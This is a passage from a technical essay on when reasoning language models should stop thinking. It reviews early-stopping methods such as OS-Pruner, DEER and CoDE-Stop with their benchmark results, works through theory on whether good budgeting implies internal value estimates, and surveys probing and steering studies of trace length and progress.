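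To prepare the training data, they took traces on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, cut each one after every paragraph and made the model give an answer there. This took four days on four processors for the slowest model. They then knew the payoff of stopping at each point, so they could calculate the expected payoff of any stopping policy exactly, without generating new traces. When the penalty on computation was low, a controller trained from scratch learned to continue to the end almost every time. They solved this by starting with a higher penalty and lowering it in stages.

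The controller outputs a probability of stopping. It doesn't output separate values for answering and continuing, and it doesn't receive the penalty for computation as an input. Ehab and colleagues justify their method by comparing values, but the trained controller makes no explicit comparison, so it is an example of amortized metareasoning. If it outperforms a confidence threshold, the improvement comes from what it learned to respond to.

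They compared it with three other trained methods, each of which stops when a score passes a fixed level:

- a classifier with the same architecture, which predicts whether the current answer is right
- Answer Convergence, a classifier that predicts whether the answer will stay the same to the end of the trace
- FlashThink, which uses a separate language model to judge whether the reasoning so far is sufficient

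The table shows average accuracy and reasoning tokens across GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems. Each method keeps one setting across all benchmarks. The correctness classifier uses a threshold of 0.80, the other two baselines use 0.90, and OS-Pruner uses a training penalty of 0.00002 per token. DRPO-7B is a version of the DeepSeek model already trained to reason briefly.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | DRPO-7B |
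|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 71.4%, 4,823 | 84.4%, 2,468 | 73.8%, 1,951 |
| Correctness classifier | 70.6%, 4,358 | 82.9%, 2,336 | 73.5%, 1,891 |
| Answer Convergence | 71.1%, 4,409 | 83.7%, 2,343 | 73.5%, 1,909 |
| FlashThink | 70.0%, 3,776 | 82.9%, 2,183 | 73.2%, 1,832 |
| OS-Pruner | 71.2%, 3,426 | 83.2%, 2,162 | 73.6%, 1,616 |

The cleanest comparison is between OS-Pruner and the correctness classifier, because they have the same architecture but learned to predict or optimize different things. On the DeepSeek model, OS-Pruner saved 29 percent of the tokens, compared with 10 percent for the classifier, and was slightly more accurate. The classifier rarely stopped early on the hardest problems, where confidence is seldom high. At a threshold of 0.90, it saved 0.3 percent of the tokens on AIME. However, Ehab and colleagues tried no threshold below 0.70, and a lower one might have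 narrowed the gap.

FlashThink is a stronger baseline. On GPT-OSS-20B, OS-Pruner was 0.3 points more accurate than FlashThink and used 21 fewer tokens. The paper ranks methods by a score that combines tokens saved with changes in accuracy, using each method's best setting on each benchmark. OS-Pruner's average score on GPT-OSS-20B was 0.12 and FlashThink's was 0.11, with wider margins on the DeepSeek model (0.40 against 0.29) and on DRPO-7B (0.20 against 0.09).

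The DRPO-7B figure hides a large loss of accuracy. At the setting chosen for AIME, OS-Pruner cut the average trace from 4,359 tokens to 2,006, but accuracy fell from 44.4 to 36.9 percent. The stated formula multiplies the relative loss of accuracy by seven, so the score should be about −0.64, but the paper lists 0.17. At the lower compute penalty used in the table above, accuracy on AIME fell only to 42.4 percent, and the saving shrank to 18 percent.

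The effect of early stopping also depended on how answers were collected. In the main experiment, the software opened a box for the final answer as soon as reasoning ended, so the model couldn't keep working in its reply. Under this rule, the DeepSeek model scored 77.4 percent on MATH-500 with full reasoning and 81.3 percent when the version of OS-Pruner that was slowest to stop ended its reasoning early, so stopping seemed to improve accuracy. When the model could write its reply freely, the same version of OS-Pruner lowered the score from 91.8 percent to 88.5.

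Free replies also removed most of OS-Pruner's lead over FlashThink on that model, which often resumed reasoning in the reply after an early stop. Averaged over the three benchmarks, OS-Pruner scored 73.0 percent with 4,017 tokens, including those in the reply, and FlashThink scored 72.9 percent with 4,011. Both still saved more tokens than the correctness classifier. The experiment supports the claim that a fixed threshold on correctness misses some possible savings, but in this setting a fixed threshold on a judgment of sufficiency saved about as many tokens as OS-Pruner.

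### DEER and the move to code

The adviser's problem and the theorem both assume that confidence is known exactly. In a language model it has to be measured, and a threshold rule that would otherwise work well can fail if the measurement is poor.

DEER measures confidence through trial answers. As Tan and colleagues describe it, software pauses the reasoning trace at words such as "Wait" and inserts a prompt for the final answer. The model writes a trial answer, and the software averages the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. If the average exceeds a fixed threshold, the software ends the reasoning. Otherwise, it discards the trial answer and resumes the trace.

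For mathematics, this confidence is a good cue to the value of computation. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) took 480 traces that Nemotron-Nano-8B wrote on AIME 2024 problems and cut them just before every "Wait". At points with higher confidence, the current answer was more often right and finishing the trace brought a much smaller gain on average, with little left to gain at the highest levels. Yet the model typically wrote another 1,766 tokens after first reaching a confidence of 0.95.

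The same paper is mainly about training models to predict their own confidence, but it also compares DEER with full reasoning on five benchmarks. The table gives accuracy on four of them, without DEER and with DEER at a threshold of 0.95. In HumanEval the model writes short Python functions, and in LiveCodeBench it solves programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GSM8K | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
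|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 42.5%, 39.8% | 91.8%, 89.2% | 89.7%, 47.1% | 44.2%, 17.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 35.0%, 24.2% | 91.2%, 90.4% | 93.2%, 82.9% | 42.1%, 31.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.2%, 40.4% | 94.8%, 84.8% | 93.3%, 50.8% | 46.8%, 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.7%, 52.7% | 94.0%, 94.0% | 95.9%, 90.6% | 53.5%, 51.1% |

On Nemotron, DEER with a confidence threshold of 0.95 lost less than three points on each mathematics benchmark but almost half the accuracy on HumanEval. The average HumanEval response shrank from 3,600 tokens to 511, including the trial programs, so DEER was stopping the model almost as soon as it began. On GPT-OSS-20B, the same threshold almost never stopped a trace in mathematics. The same confidence evidently means different things for different models and tasks.

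The way DEER elicits a trial answer may explain much of the failure on code. For mathematics, the trial answer is usually a short number. For programs, the inserted prompt opens a block of Python code, and the confidence score covers at most the first 50 tokens that follow. A program often begins with import statements and a function header that the question has already supplied, which the model can easily predict whether or not it has worked out a solution.

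Averaging makes this worse. Suppose 47 of the 50 tokens are certain and the other three, which determine the method, each have a probability of 0.5. Hosseini and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.5 raised to the power 3/50, or 0.96. That passes the threshold, although the model would choose all three uncertain tokens only one time in eight. A numerical answer of three such tokens would score 0.5, and the model would continue reasoning.

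The researchers didn't test this explanation, for example by scoring the whole program or only its later lines. When they raised the threshold to 0.98, Nemotron's accuracy on HumanEval recovered to only 60.7 percent, 29 points below full reasoning, so many poor trial programs must have scored above 0.98. We would expect this if most of the scored tokens were routine.

Code prompts can't explain why Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by ten points on GSM8K and almost 19 on AIME, because the trial answers there were ordinary boxed numbers. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same first author, reports that Qwen3-4B's accuracy with DEER stayed at 94.8 percent on GSM8K and fell only from 69.1 to 68.1 percent on two years of AIME problems.

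A missing safeguard may explain the difference. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), DEER's developers noticed that Qwen3 models were overconfident, so they also required the model to produce its end-of-reasoning token after the trial answer. The account of the run with the ten-point loss mentions only the confidence condition. The same paper also tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500. Confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy of the versions tested. The end-of-reasoning token alone, which reflects stopping behavior the model learned in training, did better.

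These failures are stronger evidence against one way of measuring confidence than against stopping by cues. A system that used the same 50 tokens to estimate the value of continuing would make the same mistake, because it too would take a routine opening as a sign that the program was nearly finished.

### How confidence changes over time

A single confidence reading also doesn't show how confidence changed over the trace. Hosseini and colleagues studied confidence dynamics by tracking trial answers along whole traces. Qwen3-4B averaged 12,000 tokens on AIME traces that ended in a right answer and more than 25,000 on those that ended in a wrong one. Confidence usually rose early and stayed high on the successful traces. It fluctuated on the unsuccessful ones but tended to rise by the end, so high confidence late in a trace was a poor sign of success. Confidence in the early steps better distinguished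 successful traces from unsuccessful ones.

The researchers' method, CoDE-Stop, uses this history to detect when a model is stuck. Let cᵢ be the confidence at step i. The method records a warning whenever

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55.

The left side is the confidence the model would reach at the next step if the latest change repeated. For example, if confidence is now 0.60 and has just fallen from 0.70, the projection is 0.50 and the method records a warning. If it has instead just risen to 0.60 from 0.50, the projection is 0.70 and the method records no warning.

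Each warning adds to a running score. When the trace has reached token T, a warning from token Tᵢ has weight log(T/Tᵢ) + 1, so by token 8,000 a warning from token 1,000 counts about three times as much as a new one. Reasoning stops when the score reaches a limit or when confidence passes a threshold, which starts at 0.9 and rises over the first two steps. In the adviser's problem, the threshold should fall instead. But the limit on the score lets the method give up at any level of confidence, which the adviser's policy also allows and DEER does not.

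The overall results show a modest trade and no clear victory. This table gives average accuracy and total tokens, including trial answers, over four mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4%, 8,344 | 77.4%, 6,294 | 76.9%, 5,960 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3%, 7,532 | 79.6%, 4,684 | 78.1%, 4,287 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0%, 7,514 | 64.2%, 6,292 | 63.3%, 5,848 |
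| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.2%, 5,729 | 72.0%, 4,830 | 71.3%, 4,622 |

CoDE-Stop used 4 to 8 percent fewer tokens than DEER but was 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate. A small change to DEER's threshold might produce a similar tradeoff.

Hosseini and colleagues found stronger evidence that how confidence changes during a trace matters by changing one part of CoDE-Stop at a time. Recording a warning whenever confidence was low gave a worse tradeoff between accuracy and tokens than using the projection. Giving late warnings more weight than early ones also worsened the tradeoff. They then compared CoDE-Stop with a version of DEER that gives up after 40 steps regardless of confidence. This step limit saved tokens on traces that were going to fail, but CoDE-Stop saved more at the same accuracy.

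Much of the benefit nevertheless comes from longer traces accumulating higher scores. When the researchers rescaled the weights to prevent this, the savings almost disappeared. Not every cue from a trace's history is useful, either. A rule based on whether trial answers had converged cut Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 78.4 to 51.1 percent, because early answers can agree and still be wrong.

CoDE-Stop also relies on information that a model answering assorted questions wouldn't have. The researchers tuned the limit on warnings with 40 competition problems, then scaled it for each benchmark by how long the model usually reasons on it. A model that receives a word problem followed by an olympiad problem would have to infer the right limit from each question.

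## Whether good budgeting at many prices forces value estimates into the network

A confidence threshold that suits one price of computation is too high or too low at another, so a network that budgets well at every price must do more than compare its confidence with a fixed threshold. Defenders of the explicit view would like to conclude that it must estimate what computation is worth. A proof would let them establish this without inspecting the network.

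### From behavior to structure

Scott Garrabrant asked the general version of this question in 2019, when he asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests that such an architecture would contain a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values for choosing among those results. Explicit metareasoning is a small-scale example of this architecture.

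A lookup table seems to show that a network can budget well at many prices without estimating what computation is worth. The table lists every sequence of observations an agent could receive, with the action the agent would take after each. It behaves exactly like the agent without predicting or comparing anything. Such a table could exist for any policy that performs well, but it would be enormous. Even with only two possible observations per step, it would need more than a million rows for the twentieth step alone. The essay therefore proposes excluding tables by limiting the length of a policy's description, or by requiring good performance in environments the table doesn't cover.

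Garrabrant's fuller conjecture allows the agent-like structure to be either in the system itself or in its causal history, because the process that worked out what to write in the table may have been agent-like. The conjecture can therefore hold on the amortized view, where training weighs the costs and benefits and the network keeps only the results, estimating nothing at run time. A theorem that placed a world model and a search process inside the system would be stronger, but John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) describes that theorem as a goal that nobody had reached.

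### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Researchers have proved weaker results about the information a capable agent must contain. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study environments with a finite number of states, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as a good approximation of those probabilities, and prove that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, an observer can calculate a world model from its choices alone, however the agent works inside.

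The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30 percent of the time, and an observer wants to find that figure by questioning the robot.

1. The observer sets a goal that the robot can meet in either of two ways. It must push the door ten times, and the door must open either at most k times or more than k times.
2. The robot must commit itself first, by turning left for "at most k" or right for "more than k".
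3. The observer repeats this for each k from 0 to 10 and notes where the robot changes from right to left.

The robot can't influence the door, so it does best by betting on the more likely result. The door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65, so a competent robot turns right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. If the robot switches at 3, the observer can infer that the door opens between 26 and 36 percent of the time. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 30, which narrows the range to roughly 29.6 to 30.6 percent.

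Richens and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for imperfect agents. If an agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on every goal with up to 100 sub-goals, their method estimates a probability of 0.3 to within 0.07. They also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, but because they did well on average, the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

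The theorem itself assumes that the agent never randomizes, sees the full state of the environment and meets the standard on every goal. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the first two assumptions and needed far fewer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random choices and partial observation, and replaces the standard for every goal with a limit on average regret. Regret here is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up. If the better of two opposite bets wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, then

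regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Good performance constrains an agent's choices only where they make a real difference. If the better bet wins 80 percent of the time, a regret of 0.03 means that the agent picks the worse one only 4 percent of the time. If the better bet wins 51 percent of the time, the same regret allows the agent to pick the worse one three times in four.

Nayebi uses this to show what an agent must remember when it can't see everything. If two histories call for opposite bets, both with high confidence, and the agent's memory is the same after either, it must lose at least one of the bets. An agent with low enough regret must therefore have different memories after such histories.

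But simple bets don't reveal how likely an event is. An agent that always backs the likelier side makes the same choice whether the event has a 60 or 90 percent chance of happening. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. If a competent agent prefers betting on the event to a 70 percent lottery but not to an 80 percent one, the event's probability is between 70 and 80 percent.

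Nayebi also states two limits on these results. First, an agent doesn't need an accurate model for goals that last only one step. Richens and colleagues proved a version of this by constructing an agent that is optimal for every such goal but whose choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Second, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

### The price at which a controller switches

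None of these papers covers when to stop thinking, so the following derivation is our own. In it, the price of computation takes the place of the adjustable lottery.

Imagine a controller that decides after each block of reasoning whether to continue. A stopping plan is any rule that begins with at least one more block and then determines when to stop, depending on what the reasoning turns up. Let G be the plan's expected gain in the chance of a right answer and C the expected number of tokens it uses. At a price of λ per token, the plan has a net value of G − λC. An optimal controller continues when some plan has a positive net value, which means that G/C is greater than λ for that plan. So it continues at every price below the highest such ratio and stops at every price above it:

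switching price = the highest G/C of any stopping plan.

Suppose that 1,000 more tokens would raise the chance of a right answer by 0.10 in one state and by 0.30 in another, and that no other plan helps. The switching prices are then 0.0001 and 0.0003 per token.

| Price per token | Net value and best decision, gain of 0.10 | Net value and best decision, gain of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.05, continue | 0.25, continue |
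| 0.0002 | −0.10, stop | 0.10, continue |
| 0.0004 | −0.30, stop | −0.10, stop |

A controller trained only at a price of 0.00005 may treat the two states alike, since continuing is right in both. This is Nayebi's second limit applied to budgeting, since training at that one price never tests the difference between the states. To be right at every price, a controller must distinguish them, because at 0.0002 it has to stop in one and continue in the other.

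The switching price depends on everything the best plan might do later. In the earlier example with two blocks of reasoning, writing only one block gains nothing on average. Always writing both gains 0.135, or 0.068 per block. Writing the second block only if the first succeeds gains 0.125 and uses 1.5 blocks on average, or 0.083 per block. The switching price is the highest of these ratios, 0.083 per block. After the first block, it rises to 0.25 if the approach has worked and falls to 0.02 if it has failed.

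The switching price is related to the Gittins index. Scully and Terenin describe the idea behind that index as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. In the Pandora's box problem, the index is the break-even prize for a fixed opening fee, whereas the switching price is the break-even fee for a fixed answer in hand.

Two states can have the same ratio of gain to tokens but different net values. A gain of 0.10 from 1,000 tokens and a gain of 0.40 from 4,000 have the same switching price, 0.0001 per token, but at a price of 0.00005 their net values are 0.05 and 0.20. An observer can recover these values by running the controller at many prices and counting its tokens. A small increase in the price lowers the best net payoff by that increase times the expected number of tokens, so adding up these reductions from the current price to the switching price gives the whole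 net value. For the two states, the sums are 1,000 × 0.00005 = 0.05 and 4,000 × 0.00005 = 0.20. Economists measure a buyer's gain from a purchase the same way and call it consumer surplus. If the controller is optimal at every price, the observer doesn't need to know which answers are right.

But the controller's next decision depends only on the ratio of the gain to the number of tokens, so being right at every price doesn't require it to represent the two separately, as a forecaster like Re-FORC does.

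### Information without an estimate

A controller that decides correctly at every price must therefore contain information about the value of computation. Anyone who can run it can find the switching price by holding the question and trace fixed and varying the price until the decision changes. This satisfies grade 1 in a broad sense. A simple probe might still fail to find the switching price, because the network only has to output yes or no at a given price and may never calculate the switching price as a number.

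The derivation doesn't establish grade 2 or grade 3, because it concerns only the controller's inputs and outputs. The same is true of an older family of results descended from the good regulator theorem, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes these results as behavioral and says that they imply nothing about internal structure except that it must produce the behavior. Richens and colleagues similarly caution that their own theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that many artificial-life systems perform tasks with no apparent model, and recast the theorem as a claim about how an observer can interpret a successful system.

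Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* comes closer to a structural result. It considers a system that receives data, stores a summary and then learns which of many games it has to play. If storage is limited and the games are varied enough, the smallest summary that permits optimal play contains exactly the probabilities of the possible situations, given the data. The price of computation could serve as the game. If a network had to compress the question and trace into a small memory before learning the price, that memory would have to determine the switching price.

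Language models don't fit these conditions well. A user normally chooses an effort level before the reasoning starts, so the model can decide for that level alone. It can also look back at the question and the trace when it decides, which removes most of the pressure to summarize them.

A designer can make a network output an explicit value estimate by making every decision depend on one number. *NeurWIN* (Nakhleh, Ganji and colleagues, 2021) does this for projects whose state keeps changing whether or not anyone works on them, such as wireless connections waiting for a turn to transmit. The network reads a project's state and outputs a single number. During training, a step outside the network compares this number with the cost λ of working on the project and favors working on it when the number is higher. The right number is the Whittle index, the highest cost at which working on the project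 is still the best choice. Nakhleh and colleagues proved that if a higher cost always makes working on a project less attractive, a network that performs close enough to the optimum at the relevant costs must output nearly the right index.

The number in NeurWIN is an estimate that the system uses, so the arrangement meets grade 2. But the proof depends on a design in which decisions pass through that one number. A language model that receives an effort level as part of its input can get from that input to a decision by many routes, which need not all pass through a single number.

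### Small errors and few effort levels

Real controllers make mistakes, so their switching prices are inexact, but those prices can still differ between states. Suppose a controller never loses more than 0.02 of expected payoff on any decision. In a state where 1,000 tokens gain 0.10, it may switch anywhere between 0.00008 and 0.00012 per token, since a wrong decision in that range loses at most 0.02. In a state where they gain 0.30, it may switch between 0.00028 and 0.00032. The ranges don't overlap, so the controller still has to distinguish the states. Treating them alike at a price of 0.0002 would require a tolerance of 0.10, because the controller would lose that much in one of the two states.

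The number of prices also matters. A controller that has to be right only at prices of 0.00005 and 0.0004 can treat these two states alike without making a mistake. In general, K prices can sort states into at most K + 1 groups by their switching prices.

Nayebi's lottery theorem shows how the two problems combine. If the agent faces K lottery levels, evenly spaced, and has an average regret of δ, the observer can recover probabilities with a mean squared error of at most

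2δ + 1/(4K²).

With one level and no regret, the bound is 0.25, which is hardly better than guessing. With five levels it falls to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. An average regret of only 0.01 then raises the bound to 0.03, so after the first few levels, an observer learns more from an agent with lower regret than from extra levels. This bound applies to probabilities, not switching prices, but by the same reasoning, an observer can only roughly locate the switching prices of a model with five effort levels from its behavior.

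Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that, starting from complete ignorance about an environment with n states and m actions, learning an optimal policy for one reward function provides exactly n log m bits of information about it. With two actions, that is only one bit per state. A stopping policy for one price likewise contains one yes or no for each state. Five prices can separate the states into six groups, which provides at most 2.6 bits per state.

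Existing systems differ in how many prices they have to handle. Re-FORC has to distinguish states at whatever price a user sets, while each OS-Pruner policy handles only one price. Five optimal OS-Pruner policies, each for a different price, would together place every state's switching price in one of six ranges. But each policy would need to represent only whether to stop at its own price, not which range the switching price falls in.

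### A stored table of thresholds

One network could imitate such a collection by storing a different threshold for each price. The counter in the two-option problem shows how well this can work. Applying the formula for the switching price to each possible lead gives the following table:

| Price per simulation | Lead at which to stop |
|---|---|
| Above 0.028 | 0 (never simulate) |
| 0.0085 to 0.028 | 1 |
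| 0.0044 to 0.0085 | 2 |
| 0.0024 to 0.0044 | 3 |

With this table, the counter makes the best decision at every price above 0.0024. It still only counts successes and failures, then looks up a limit.

The table also makes the test for grade 2 harder to apply. At a price of 0.006, pushing the count from one to two makes the counter stop. Cutting the price to 0.004 makes it resume, as if the push had lowered an estimate of value and the price cut had offset it. Changing the price no longer distinguishes the counter from a network that estimates value, because the table has an entry for each price.

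A researcher can still detect the table by changing something it leaves out, such as the stakes. If the stakes double at a price of 0.006, the counter still stops at a lead of two, although the best limit is now three. Training with varied stakes could teach a network a larger table, but the researcher could then vary something else.

A limit on the length of a policy's description rules out a table of every possible text, but it doesn't rule out a table of confidence thresholds. A model that sorted questions into 1,000 kinds and stored a threshold for each kind at each of five effort levels would need only 5,000 numbers, and many language models have billions of parameters. The thresholds would work well wherever the kind of question and the model's confidence together determined the switching price, but badly on questions unlike any of the 1,000 kinds, or where two states with the same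 confidence had different prospects of improving with more computation.

Good budgeting in unfamiliar conditions is therefore better evidence of a value estimate than good budgeting at any number of familiar prices. It still isn't conclusive, because a network might learn a smooth formula relating the threshold to the price, which would also give sensible thresholds at prices the network wasn't trained on.

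## What has been found inside trained networks

Good budgeting alone doesn't show whether a network estimates the value of computation, so researchers have also examined activations, the numbers a network computes while processing its input. A probe shows what information the activations contain. Steering changes the activations, usually by adding a vector to them, to test whether the change affects the network's behavior.

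A probe can detect information that the network never uses, and it may detect something other than what it was meant to measure. For example, if long questions usually lead to long traces, a probe for trace length may only be detecting the length of the question.

Steering gives stronger evidence, because a vector that changes behavior must affect something the network uses. But it doesn't show what the vector represents. In the two-option problem, changing the counter from zero to two triggered stopping, although the counter held no estimate of value. A strong enough push can also disrupt a network so badly that almost any of its behavior changes.

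Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, show that probing a network and editing its activations can give very different results. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. One probe predicted which way the player would leave each square, with an F1 score of 72 out of 100 (F1 penalizes both false alarms and missed cases). When the researchers edited the activations to change this prediction, the player's move changed to match in only 7 percent of cases. A probe for the direction in which each box would move scored 86, and edits to that prediction worked in 49 percent of cases. The network's moves evidently depend much more on its plan for the boxes than on its plan for the player, although probes can read both.

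### Trace length

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the length of a model's reasoning is set before the reasoning starts. They recorded the activations at the token that opens the reasoning trace and trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens would follow. The questions came from MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, from which MATH-500 is drawn. The correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 0.84 in the example the paper highlights.

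Sheng and colleagues then averaged the activations for each level of difficulty and subtracted the level 1 average from each of the other four. The resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. Subtracting the same average from unrelated vectors would give them similarities of only about 0.5. The vectors were also larger for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model wrote on those problems.

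To test whether the models use this direction, the researchers added or subtracted a small multiple of the average vector at every layer and position. The reasoning usually got longer when they added it and shorter when they subtracted it, while the final answer stayed about the same length. The table gives reasoning tokens and accuracy outside mathematics, at the strongest settings they tried.

| Model and test | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
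|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, science questions | 1,022, 5.7% | 6,998, 33.9% | 8,380, 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, science questions | 886, 15.4% | 6,366, 50.8% | 5,137, 50.2% |
| QwQ-32B, science questions | 6,490, 48.4% | 8,088, 60.6% | 9,863, 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, code execution | 1,972, 26.3% | 4,682, 8.7% | 10,482, 0.8% |

More reasoning helped the seven-billion-parameter model and hurt QwQ-32B. The smallest model's accuracy on code fell almost to zero as its traces more than doubled in length, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting its instructions or reaching its length limit. Adding the vector shortened the 14-billion-parameter model's traces. The vector therefore influences how much a model reasons, though not always as expected, and regardless of whether more reasoning would help.

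Part of the effect comes through the token that ends the reasoning. Subtracting the vector raised this token's logit, and adding the vector lowered it. The logits of other tokens changed much less.

Sheng and colleagues also multiplied the closing token's logit by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.8, the seven-billion-parameter model reasoned for 11,309 tokens on average and answered nothing correctly. With a factor of 2, it reasoned for 1,013 tokens, then wrote 5,795 more in its answer, and its accuracy fell from 92 to 56 percent. They conclude that the change in the logit results from the model's planning rather than causing it.

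Multiplying the logit is a harsh test of that idea, however. If the closing token has a logit of 30 and the next most likely token has 28, multiplying 30 by 0.8 gives 24, which cuts the closing token's odds against the other token by a factor of about 400. Adding or subtracting a small fixed amount would be a fairer comparison with steering.

### Does the length probe read difficulty?

A model's trace length can also be predicted from features of the input. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tried to predict length with a nonlinear probe on 12 tasks, ranging from logic puzzles to common-sense questions. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the same tasks. Predictions made at the start of a trace were unreliable on most tasks.

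The exceptions were deciding whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence, and finding the largest sum obtainable from a list without using two neighboring items. The model works through these lists item by item, so a longer list produces a longer trace, and a probe can predict trace length from list length.

This shortcut isn't available when the model receives a list of one-way links and must decide whether they lead from one point to another. The model traces the links one at a time, so the length of its reasoning depends on how far apart the points are, which can't be inferred from the length of the list. The probe predicted the length of the reasoning poorly on this task.

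Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the model's final answer from its activations. On the odd-or-even task, the predicted probability of the right answer for their smaller model was 0.51 after it had counted the second-last digit and 0.97 after the last. The model apparently didn't work out the answer before finishing its written count, so it is unlikely to have planned the whole trace in detail.

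This study may underestimate how well a probe can predict length at the start of the trace. For each layer, the researchers trained one probe for all tasks and positions, using a small sample of positions, so few of the training examples can have come from the first tokens. Sheng and colleagues trained theirs on one dataset, using only the activations at the opening token. Xu and colleagues plot the length predictions but don't report correlations, so we can't compare their results directly with the 0.84.

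Even so, difficulty alone could account for much of that figure. Suppose the five levels are equally common, with average traces of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, and that lengths within each level have a standard deviation of 1,000. A probe that detected only the level would reach a correlation of 0.82 without predicting any of the variation within a level. A better test would be to calculate the correlation separately at each level and compare the probe with a predictor given only the question's length and topic.

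Sheng and colleagues separated length from value more clearly in another experiment. They altered 100 ordinary questions with an attack that makes models reason for longer while keeping their accuracy about the same. The probe predicted longer traces for the altered questions, even though the extra reasoning gained little.

These findings don't reach grade 1 for the value of computation. Trace length helps determine how much computation the reasoning will use, but not how much the answer will improve. Steering shows that the models use something along the difficulty direction, but a learned rule that gives more tokens to harder-looking problems would explain most of the results.

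### Progress through a trace

A model might also track how much of its reasoning remains. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided traces on about 25,000 mathematics questions into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token came from. Random guesses would be right 10 percent of the time.

On traces of up to 16,000 tokens, probes in the middle layers of three small models were right 30 to 36 percent of the time. On longer traces, accuracy fell to 25 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, 21 percent for Qwen3-4B and 13 percent for DeepScaleR-1.5B. DeepScaleR's average error on long traces was almost three parts out of ten, which is worse than the 2.5 that would result from always choosing the fifth part.

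One would expect this if the probes mostly read the token's position. If a typical trace has 6,000 tokens, a probe that divides position by typical length would place token 3,000 at the halfway point, even in a trace of 24,000 tokens, where it is only an eighth of the way through. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that token position and expected length may explain part of their result.

Adding the question's activations didn't consistently improve the linear probe's estimate of progress. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the model forms a length plan from the question and uses it later, because a linear probe can't divide the current position by the planned length.

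Even a perfect progress probe would show only when a model will stop, not whether it should. For example, two traces may both be 90 percent complete when one is about to correct an error and the other is repeating itself. A representation of progress therefore doesn't meet any of the three grades.

### Do models know when to stop?

Models often continue reasoning after reaching the right answer. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model reached the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before ending its reasoning. They argue that models can nevertheless detect when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this ability.

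Their evidence comes from the search described earlier, not from probes. That search beat ordinary sampling by keeping the candidate traces with the highest average log-probability. Widening it shortened the traces further and raised accuracy, until both leveled off. When the closing token appeared among the likely next tokens of a retained trace, it consistently ranked first.

A wider search ends sooner partly because it stops as soon as one candidate finishes its reasoning. But the version that kept the candidates with the most probable latest token stopped the same way, and its accuracy fell. The average log-probability must therefore contain some information about which short traces are good.

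That information need not be an estimate of when to stop. Detours and corrections may contain less predictable words, which would lower the average predictability of the whole trace. A search that favors high averages would then select direct solutions without estimating what more reasoning would achieve.

Huang and colleagues also used a version of the search in training. For each question, the model ordinarily produces eight traces, and reinforcement learning favors the better ones. They replaced two of the eight with traces from the search. The table shows the results on MATH-500 for a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

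| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 3,871 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 92.0% | 3,219 |
| With two traces from the search | 93.0% | 2,141 |

After this training, the model generated shorter traces without search. The improvement shows that the original model's probabilities contained useful information that ordinary sampling didn't use. This meets grade 1 at most, and only in a broad sense, because an outside program can use the information to find better stopping points. The trained model may simply have learned to write more direct traces, and the experiment doesn't identify anything inside it that represents the value of continuing.

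### Learning to report confidence

In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini and colleagues found that training a model only to report its confidence, a method called ConfSFT, also made it reason for less time.

The training has four steps:

1. The model writes ordinary traces on problems from past AIME competitions.
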